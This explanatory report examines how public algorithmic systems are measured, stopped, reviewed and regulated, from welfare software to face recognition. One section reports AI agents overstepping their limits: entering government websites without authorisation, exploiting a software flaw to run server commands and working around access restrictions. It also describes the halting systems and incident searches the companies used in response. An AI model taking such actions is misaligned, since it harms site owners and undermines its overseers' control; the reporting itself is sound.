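Indiana hired IBM to modernise and run much of its welfare administration. Thousands of people then lost food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. According to Redden and colleagues, IBM expected the state to keep to the contract even though the system did not work as promised. Indiana ended the contract in 2009, and the two sides sued each other. A judge first ordered the state to pay IBM $52 million. After appeals, the courts found that IBM had materially breached the contract, and in 2017 a judge ordered IBM to pay the state a net $78 million.

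Indiana was able to stop its system, but doing so carried a large financial risk that few local councils could afford. A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can ask for the right to suspend the system without penalty, copies of all decisions and logs, and the supplier's help in moving cases elsewhere. Of the 61 cancelled systems in Redden and colleagues' study, six ended partly because of problems with procurement or ownership.

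Money already spent on a system is a weaker reason to keep running it than it seems. Michigan could not have recovered the $47 million it spent on MiDAS by letting the system accuse more people. The stopping rule therefore leaves out past spending, but the comparison should include the future costs of ending a contract or running a fallback. Officials may still hesitate to stop an expensive system because doing so draws attention to the decision to buy it.

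Other systems may also rely on the output. Switching off the software that issued Michigan's fraud findings would not by itself have stopped the state from taking wages and tax refunds to collect on earlier findings. In Australia, a second agency kept warning people about a penalty for months after the employment department had paused it. An agency can avoid some of this by listing everyone who receives a system's output and, when the system stops, telling them which results to disregard.

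### How public systems have actually been stopped

Redden and colleagues collected 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. They found the systems by asking experts and searching press reports and government documents, mostly during 2020. They coded the reasons for each cancellation and examined 12 cases in detail. A cancellation could have several reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

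| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical press investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
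| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |

In 31 of these 61 cases, a public body had already put the system into use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, and the other 12 systems ended during development or after a pilot. Government reviews or legal challenges led to the cancellation of 18 of the 31 systems in use, and critical press coverage played a part in 17. At least 58% of the systems in use therefore stopped after outside pressure, and the share could be much higher, depending on how many systems are in both groups.

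In Los Angeles, community groups campaigned against two predictive policing programmes and called for the police department's inspector general to review them. The review found a range of problems, and the department suspended one programme in 2019 and the other in 2020. The process was more orderly in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which tried its own predictive policing software for four years, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue.

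The study relied heavily on public sources, so it probably missed many systems that agencies switched off quietly, and outside pressure is likely to be less common than it suggests. The study also can't show how often campaigns fail. Eight of the ten legal challenges in it succeeded, but a system that survived a lawsuit would not have been included.

Later research only partly fills the gap. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) analysed 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It found a common process in which someone discovered the system and diagnosed a problem, and publicity and negotiation then led to a decision. This fits the Data Justice Lab's findings, but these cases, too, were chosen because people had raised concerns about harm.

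The Dutch audit office got a different picture by surveying organisations directly about their systems. Most of the systems that organisations had stopped using had worked as well as expected, so organisations seem to end systems fairly often for ordinary reasons such as a lack of capacity. When a system was harming people, an outsider has usually had to expose the harm before it was corrected or stopped.

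### Two AI companies that stopped their own work

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

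OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop individual jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the software checks a job's permission each time it requests more model output. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions.

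The 35 seconds run from the decision, which can take much longer to reach. Under the August rule, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, although the monitors can now pause some jobs themselves. Most of the delay at HMRC and the Australian department also came before the decision.

Control Room also blocks all output if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This makes sense for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes computing time. But software that pays benefits should keep paying if its monitoring fails, because an unnecessary stop could leave thousands of people without income.

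Anthropic chose a narrower stop. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the impact minimal.

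*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the suspension lasts until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Evaluations could continue without the live web, but they may reveal less about how the model behaves on it.

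Both companies control the models, the computers and the logs, so they had fewer obstacles than an agency that depends on a supplier. They also set their own conditions for resuming and decide whether they have met them. Stopping was much easier because no member of the public was waiting for a payment or a medical decision while the work was stopped.

### Finding the people already harmed

Stopping a system protects only the people whose cases come later. To find the people it has already harmed, an organisation needs to know which version of the software handled each case, what information it had, what it decided and what happened next. The Australian department initially recommended no compensation for some people because its own files on them contained too little information.

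A search can miss incidents even when the records exist, as happened in an earlier Anthropic investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 records of its security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search overlooked a set of records from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them.

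Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a method that independently finds four out of four known incidents could still, at 95% confidence, be catching as few as 47% of all incidents. Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four incidents, which it could do only because it had kept the records.

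A benefits agency would have far fewer files to search, but it faces the same danger of searching an incomplete list.

### Paying for the harm

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) covers how four Australian government bodies compensate people for official mistakes: the departments of Home Affairs, Finance, and Foreign Affairs and Trade, and Services Australia, which pays benefits. It describes their handling of claims as "defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and untimely".

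The agencies applied the law inflexibly, gave claimants too little help, did not correct large-scale errors on their own initiative and failed to learn from the claims they received. The Commonwealth Ombudsman made five recommendations for changing the policy guidance and said that the same problems were almost certainly more widespread. The investigation covered only four bodies, so the wider claim is a judgement, but it fits the difficulties that jobseekers had with the employment department.

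Waiting for claims is a poor way to compensate people for a mass error, because each victim has to learn of the mistake, find the evidence and apply. By April 2026, HMRC had compensated 51 people, about 0.4% of the 14,400 eligible families whose payments it had stopped. The Australian employment department reviewed the unlawful cancellations itself, and by December 2025 it had paid 63% of the people affected. The losses differed, and many British families may have had nothing further to claim once HMRC restored their payments, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

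Redress also has to cover more than the original payment. Someone wrongly accused of fraud may have borrowed money, lost a home or damaged their credit. Michigan refunded the money it had wrongly collected, but agreed to a $20 million settlement for the wider harm only in 2022, seven years after the software stopped issuing findings on its own.

Before launch, an agency can estimate how much money to set aside for errors by multiplying the number of actions by the likely error rate and the average loss per error. If it can't estimate the error rate, it can't estimate this amount, which is another reason to start with a cap.

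Compensation also affects when an agency will choose to stop. If it receives the full benefit *B* of each right action and pays *c* for each wrong one, it breaks even when the share of its actions that are wrong is *B*/(*B* + *c*). With *H* = 3*B*, an agency that pays nothing never saves money by stopping. One that pays a third of the harm breaks even when 50% of its actions are wrong, and one that pays for all of it breaks even at the correct threshold of 25%.

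An agency that pays compensation from its own budget has a reason to avoid mistakes, but also a reason to reject claims and avoid looking for victims. Paying from a central fund removes both reasons, because the agency no longer pays for its mistakes. It is probably better to charge the agency and give a separate body the power to search its records and decide who is owed money.

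## Who can review such a system from outside, and what can they demand?

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and then win approval from the public or a body that answers to the public, before using it in a high-stakes decision. He calls this institutional oversight. It is one kind of institutional review, in which a body with its own standing and powers examines a system. Under the human-oversight rules he criticises, opponents usually have to prove that a system does harm after it is already in use.

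### Green's two stages

The agency first rules out uses that no level of accuracy could justify. Green's examples of these "red lines" include facial recognition and predictive policing, though many police forces would disagree. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the task it will perform and its code and training data are open to inspection. The more harm an error would do, the more rigorous the tests must be.

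| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software makes most or all decisions | People decide by default |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide by default | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency where people make the decisions by default may add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves those decisions. Green wants agencies to test people and the algorithm together, starting with laypeople, who are quick to recruit, and then moving on to the officials who will use it. He found no policy that required such tests before launch. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff respond to the algorithm, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

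Michigan's MiDAS would probably have failed the first stage. A trial on a few hundred old claims with known weekly earnings would have revealed the fault in its averaging before the state used the software to accuse anyone.

For the second stage, Green points to existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants a new surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal. Under the federal "notice-and-comment" procedure, American agencies publish a draft regulation, accept comments and explain how the final rule responds to them, and courts can check whether they did. Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

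A vote gives a system democratic backing, but it is a weak test of the statistics. Councillors may also approve a fraud check because the people it will hurt are few or unpopular. Another objection is that the scheme demands more of software than of the officials it would replace, whose errors may also go uncounted. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. But in practice the old procedure will usually continue while the agency gathers its evidence, so a slow approval does harm when the software is better.

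The larger weakness is that approval applies only to the system as it stood on the day of the vote. HMRC staff, for example, changed the Child Benefit check without telling the cross-government board that had recommended it. Green's proposal includes monitoring that might reveal such a change, but it does not require the agency to seek approval again.

### Six kinds of reviewer

Most outside reviewers arrive after launch. Their powers vary by country and by statute, but they usually look like this.

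| Reviewer | When it acts | What it can obtain | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Before launch or a major change | What the organisation chooses to show | Rarely; it advises |
| Elected council with a veto | Before launch | Reports that the agency must supply | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Audit office | Mostly after launch | A public body's records | No; it recommends |
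| Ombudsman | After complaints, or on its own initiative | Documents and answers from officials | No; it recommends |
| Regulator | Mostly after launch | Whatever its statute allows, often company records | Often, by order or settlement |
| Court | After someone sues | Evidence relevant to the case | Yes |

An ethics board can act early and cheaply, but it depends on developers to be candid. In 2020 the developers of a model for predicting serious violence told the ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, that a coding error had made the model look much more accurate than it was. The committee could consider the error only because the developers had found and disclosed it.

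Audit offices and ombudsmen can carry out their own investigations. Britain's National Audit Office obtained HMRC's records and worked out how much of the Child Benefit failure was due to the missing employment check. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman established how two agencies came to cancel benefits unlawfully. Neither body could order anyone to stop. The Australian department had paused those cancellations before the Ombudsman reported, and it decides for itself when to resume them.

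Courts can stop a system even when nobody knows its error rate. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to identify people at risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because the government had not disclosed how the risk model worked and outsiders could not verify what the system did. The government stopped using it. But a court can act only after someone sues, and the litigation over UnitedHealth's nH Predict has run for three years without establishing how the company used the tool.

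The reviewers with the best access to records tend to lack the power to stop a system. Councils and courts can stop one, but they depend on evidence from others, so an audit office's count is most useful when it reaches a council, regulator or court that can act on it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The main existing rules differ in how far they require organisations to measure errors, correct wrong decisions and be able to stop a system. New York City's hiring law, described later in this section, is included for comparison.

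| Rule | Requires measuring errors? | Requires a way to correct decisions? | Requires a way to stop the system? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but sets no maximum error rate | Yes, overseers must be able to override outputs | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and monitoring, with no duty to publish a rate | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Agencies must end non-compliant uses, unless they obtain a waiver | April 2026 |
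| Canada's directive | Testing and scheduled monitoring | Yes, through existing appeal routes | A backup for high-impact systems, but no trigger for stopping | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, platforms must publish error indicators | Yes, through a complaints system | No | February 2024 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No, it compares groups' selection rates | No | Only if the tool lacks a recent audit | July 2023 |

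### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring all three. It treats AI as high-risk in areas such as public benefits, credit, hiring and policing. The provider (the system's developer) must design the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Its overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must fix, withdraw or disable it.

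The provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The organisation using the system must suspend it if it seems to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities and organisations that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, according to a summary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

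Under these duties, providers state accuracy based on their own tests, which may not reflect the people the system will be used on. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. National authorities can demand documents, data and sometimes source code, and can order a provider to withdraw a system, but they have to notice the problem first.

None of the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as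 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that scores benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Those sections define which systems are high-risk and contain the rules on accuracy, human oversight and corrective action. The duty to monitor a system after release is in a different chapter, but it can have little effect before the new dates because no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

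Older systems have even longer to comply. AI components of the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and borders, have until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most other existing systems unless their design changed significantly, but it required those meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030. So a public system whose errors nobody counts today could lawfully remain outside these rules for more than three years.

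Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that existing data-protection law continues to apply alongside the Act. To check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation needs data on ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, and gives tools that assess eligibility for public services as an example.

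### The American memorandum and its deadline

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for this AI or safely stop using it.

An agency must test a system before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't see the supplier's code, it must test by other means, such as sending the software queries and observing the answers. It must keep monitoring performance, train its operators, and give people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that person works for the same agency.

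The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt. Under the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, agencies with high-impact hiring tools must likewise adopt the practices or request a waiver.

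When the deadline passed, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one pilot, but its entries for two other uses had no information about appeals.

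Some agencies complied by removing systems from the high-impact category. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, and the Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These changes look defensible, since office software is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories, which is more worrying because they run some of the systems that can do the most harm. Homeland Security, for example, uses Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs agents take of them.

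NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory recorded that monitoring procedures were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. An agency doesn't need a waiver if it changes a system's label or misses the deadline, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that agencies found the practices easy to follow.

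The memorandum probably led agencies to withdraw some systems, which few other rules have done. But it does not require them to publish an error rate. The agency that wants to use a system also decides whether it is high-impact, reviews it and grants any waiver.

### Rules that leave out simple software

OMB excludes software whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote, and the EU AI Act has a similar exclusion. Michigan's averaging, Robodebt and the Australian cancellations all came from written rules, so these laws would probably not have covered the parts that caused the harm. Legislators had reason to exclude such software, because rules on AI could otherwise apply to every spreadsheet in government. But a written rule can be wrong for thousands of people at once, and it is cheaper to audit because it is simple.

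The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers such systems. It requires federal departments to develop ways to test a system's data before launch, monitor outcomes and document decisions. Each project gets an impact level from one to four, based on a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that for projects at level two or above, the department must commission a peer review and publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

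In its 2024 form, the directive also required a backup for systems at the two highest levels, which few other rules do. However, it set no error rate at which a department must use the backup, and each department scores its own questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned further amendments for late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so some details may have changed.

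### Error rates for content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act is unusual in requiring companies to publish error rates. Online platforms that use software to find and remove illegal or prohibited posts must report each year on how they use it, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language, which can reveal software that works well in German but badly in Maltese.

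The Act does not say how to calculate the rate. Meta has reported what share of the content removed by its software it later restored, a figure similar to the reversal rates discussed earlier. Suppose software removes a million posts, users appeal 5% of the removals, and the platform restores 30% of the appealed posts. The platform could report an error rate of 1.5%. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrong removals could be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%, because nobody checked the other 950,000 posts. The figure also omits harmful posts that the software left up.

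Auditing a random sample of removed posts would give a more reliable error rate than counting successful appeals. Platforms that use different methods will publish error rates that can't be compared, and the platform that makes appealing hardest may report the lowest one.

The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits of their compliance. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws are often vague about what it means to "audit" an AI system. An auditor might confirm that a platform published an error rate without checking whether the rate was correct.

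### Rite Aid's face recognition

Under American law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this general rule to a company that had not measured its errors.

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. Its database held tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. According to the FTC's complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with people enrolled after incidents thousands of miles away, and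 it flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

The complaint accused Rite Aid of neither testing the software's accuracy before using it nor asking its suppliers whether they had. The company also had no procedure for tracking false matches. A later version let employees report a "bad match", but Rite Aid did not make sure they did. The FTC treated these omissions as part of the unfair practice, along with the poor images and the lack of staff training. Customers could hardly have avoided the harm, because the company did not tell them about the software.

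Rite Aid's settlement covers measurement, correction and shutdown. The company may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and it must delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses another automated biometric system, it must tell people when it acts against them because of a match, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it can't control the risks.

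The Rite Aid case has limits as a precedent. The company settled, so no court ruled on whether failing to measure errors is unfair in itself, and the complaint described many other failings. The order came three years after the period it covered. The FTC's powers cover businesses, not government agencies, so it could not have brought the same case against Michigan. Still, Rite Aid's ignorance of its error rate counted against it, whereas the Post Office could benefit from such ignorance in a Horizon prosecution because of the presumption that computers work.

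### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check each tool every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires only that employers publish the ratio, however low it is.

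The audit's impact ratio can show that a tool treats groups differently, but it doesn't measure the tool's error rate, such as how often it rejects someone who would have done the job well. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 and be useless at finding good ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might have no such tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have hidden its report somewhere obscure.

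An employer with no published audit might also have decided that the law did not apply. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation termed "null compliance" in the study.

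Employers who dislike their audit results also have a reason not to publish them. A single violation can cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals discrimination could help someone win a much larger lawsuit. Because unfavorable results may be missing, the published reports, in which 96% of impact ratios exceeded 0.8, are not very reassuring.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some audits used test data instead of real hiring records. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the old one's web address, which erased the previous year's results. One report disappeared before the researchers could finish checking it.

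Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that these gaps could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose the example above had another 20 applicants of unknown sex, making up 9% of all applicants, and ten of them advanced. If those ten were men and the other ten were women, the ratio for women would fall to 0.67. If the ten who advanced were women and the others were men, it would be 1.

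### The auditors audit the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that few people had grounds to complain.

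The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the department caught at most about 6% of the problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

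A 2026 audit by the Comptroller also examined how the city governs its own AI and criticised its reliance on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but a self-reported list can't show how many tools are missing, as California discovered.

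### Does outside review work?

New York's results give little reason to rely on compulsory audits that employers commission and publish themselves, and more reason to rely on reviewers who gather their own evidence. The Comptroller found far more problems than the department did in the same 32 audits. The federal inspectors who caught states manipulating food-aid error rates and the California officials who questioned agencies about their systems also found what self-reporting had missed.

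These cases show that independent reviewers find problems, but not that the systems then make fewer mistakes. Showing that would require measuring error rates before and after review and comparing them with those of similar unreviewed systems. An agency can rarely review all its systems at once, so it could make the comparison fair by reviewing them in random order. None of these studies did so. Reviewers also tend to choose systems that already look troubled, as with the scandals described earlier.

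### Approval that expires

One way to keep approvals from going out of date is to require a new review after every significant change. OMB's definition of a significant change includes changes to the conditions in which people use the software, if they make earlier evaluations misleading. HMRC's removal of the employment check would qualify. Small changes could have a lighter procedure, such as rerunning a fixed set of test cases, because agencies might avoid useful repairs if each one required a full review.

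This remedy depends on someone recognising that a change matters and reporting it. HMRC learned only after its rollout had begun that the Home Office had changed its search. An expiry date does not depend on such a report. Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

However, expiry dates are a slow check. If a harmful change occurs at a random point in the year, the next annual review will come six months later on average. HMRC's first rollout lasted about three months, so it could easily have begun and ended between two annual reviews. A reviewer therefore needs both remedies, and the agency still needs weekly sampling to find faults that no one has reported.

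Expiry also helps reviewers who have no power to stop a system, because the agency must produce fresh evidence to keep running it. For software that pays benefits, the rule should specify a fallback so that claimants aren't harmed if the agency files its paperwork late.

### Evidence in place of forms

An organisation can complete every form without learning how often it is wrong, as the Dutch city did when it registered an assessment with no error count. Rules encourage this when they require organisations to confirm that an assessment took place but not to report what it found.

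A regulator could instead require an agency to report the number of decisions, the number that reviewers sampled at random, the number of errors they found, the number of cases they could not settle, and the date of the last count. An agency that had never counted would have to report a sample of zero. Publishing these figures in a central archive would address the problem of scattered and overwritten reports that Gerchick and colleagues encountered.

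The reviewer should draw the sample, or at least recheck part of it, to prevent the kind of cheating seen in food aid. Someone must also be able to challenge an organisation's claim that a rule does not apply to it. New York's law has no formal procedure for such challenges, so a missing audit does not show whether an organisation broke the law or was exempt.

### Access to the data

Reviewers often can't get the information they need. New York's Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most employers rent their tools from suppliers, so employers and their auditors typically don't have direct access to the software's workings or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. An employer could therefore shop around for an auditor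 who asks for little.

To measure the error rate, a reviewer needs the complete list of decisions and the files for a random sample of them, but usually not the source code. To find the causes of errors, the reviewer also needs a record of software versions and a way to run test cases. Suppliers may object that access would expose trade secrets, and the people in the files have a right to privacy. Both concerns justify binding reviewers to confidentiality, as audit offices already do with tax and medical records, but they are weak reasons to refuse access altogether.

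Outside reviewers can do little with access unless they have enough staff. By the earlier estimate, a sample of 400 decisions takes one person five months, so reviewing one such sample a year from each of the 445 high-impact uses that American agencies reported for 2025 would take roughly 185 people. This figure is rough because some of the uses don't decide individual cases and some would need expensive specialists. A reviewer with a smaller budget could sample the most harmful systems every year, plus a random selection of the others, so that no agency could be sure of being left out.

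## Can a system be governed while its errors are unknown and it cannot be corrected?

An outside reviewer can inspect a system, publish a report and make recommendations, but all of this achieves little if nobody can find out how often the system is wrong or do anything about it. A short argument concludes that such a system isn't governed at all:

1. Governing a system means adjusting it, or the way people use it, in response to how it performs.
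2. Adjusting it in this way requires knowledge of its performance and a means of changing or stopping it.
3. For this system, nobody has the knowledge and nobody has the means.
4. Therefore people operate this system, but nobody governs it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. One could reject the first by saying that a system is governed if it has a policy, a responsible committee and a file of assessments. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, call these governance activity, which they think has value only if it improves what an organisation can see, decide or correct. Rost reaches a similar view using six tests of legitimate authority from political theory, including accountability and protection from arbitrary power. He finds that all six assume overseers can evaluate the system for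 themselves.

The argument is strongest against a system that takes something away from people who can't tell when it is wrong, and that the agency has no contractual right to change. It is weaker against most real systems because the third premise is seldom true for long, since an agency can usually learn the error rate by having a random sample of decisions checked. The argument also doesn't establish whether the system decides well.

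### Limiting the damage

An agency might control the harm without knowing the error rate, by limiting how many decisions the system makes before someone checks it. If volume and error rate are steady,

wrong decisions before discovery = volume × error rate × delay.

A system that makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 10% of them wrong will have made 400 wrong decisions if it is first checked after four weeks, and 9,500 if it is first checked after 95 weeks. Michigan's software issued fraud findings on its own for about 95 weeks.

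Delay does even more damage when each mistake keeps hurting someone. Suppose every wrong decision stops a person's weekly payment until the agency discovers the fault. The number of victims grows each week, and so does the time the earlier victims have gone without money. The total number of lost payments is roughly

volume × error rate × delay² / 2,

which is 800 after four weeks and about 451,000 after 95. The delay is 24 times as long, but the loss is more than 560 times as large.

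An agency that doesn't know the error rate can set it to 100% in the first formula and still get an upper limit on wrong decisions. For example, if permission to run under the earlier cap of 50 cases a week expires after eight weeks, there can be at most 400 wrong decisions. Engineers call this open-loop control, which means controlling a system without measuring its results, as a toaster's timer limits how burnt the bread can get without measuring how brown it is.

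This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can limit a system without measuring it. But a cap is itself a form of control, because someone must have the authority to impose it and the technical means to enforce it. If the cap works, then someone can stop the system. When the eight weeks end, an official who still has no error count can only guess whether to renew the permission.

### Checking the rules in advance

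People can learn about a system without counting its errors. If software applies written rules, a lawyer and a programmer can compare those rules with the law before anyone uses the software. Such a check would have caught Robodebt's income averaging.

Comparing a program's rules with the legal text works much less well when the software learns those rules from data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) separates programs that automate an existing rule, such as the conditions for a welfare benefit, from programs that use machine learning to develop the rule. In the second kind, there may be no legal text to compare the rule with, because a statute can't specify, for example, which defendants will miss their court dates.

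Even a simple, fully published model can have errors that reading it won't reveal. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use before trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds were therefore badly wrong there and led courts to detain too many people. Discovering this required local records of what defendants did.

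An agency can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing simpler software. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to calculate by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A lawyer can at least read such a formula and object to the factors it uses.

Checking in advance leaves two gaps, even for written rules. Correct rules give wrong answers when the records are wrong, as happened when Michigan's software could not read faxed forms. The law may also change after the check, as it did in Australia. An agency that cannot alter the software can then find the error by repeating the check, but cannot fix it.

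### Making someone pay for mistakes

A legislature could make an owner pay for the harm its system causes, without regulating the system itself. Like compensation from an agency's own budget, this gives the owner a reason to avoid mistakes, even if no regulator asks for an error rate. An insurer might strengthen that incentive by charging careless owners more.

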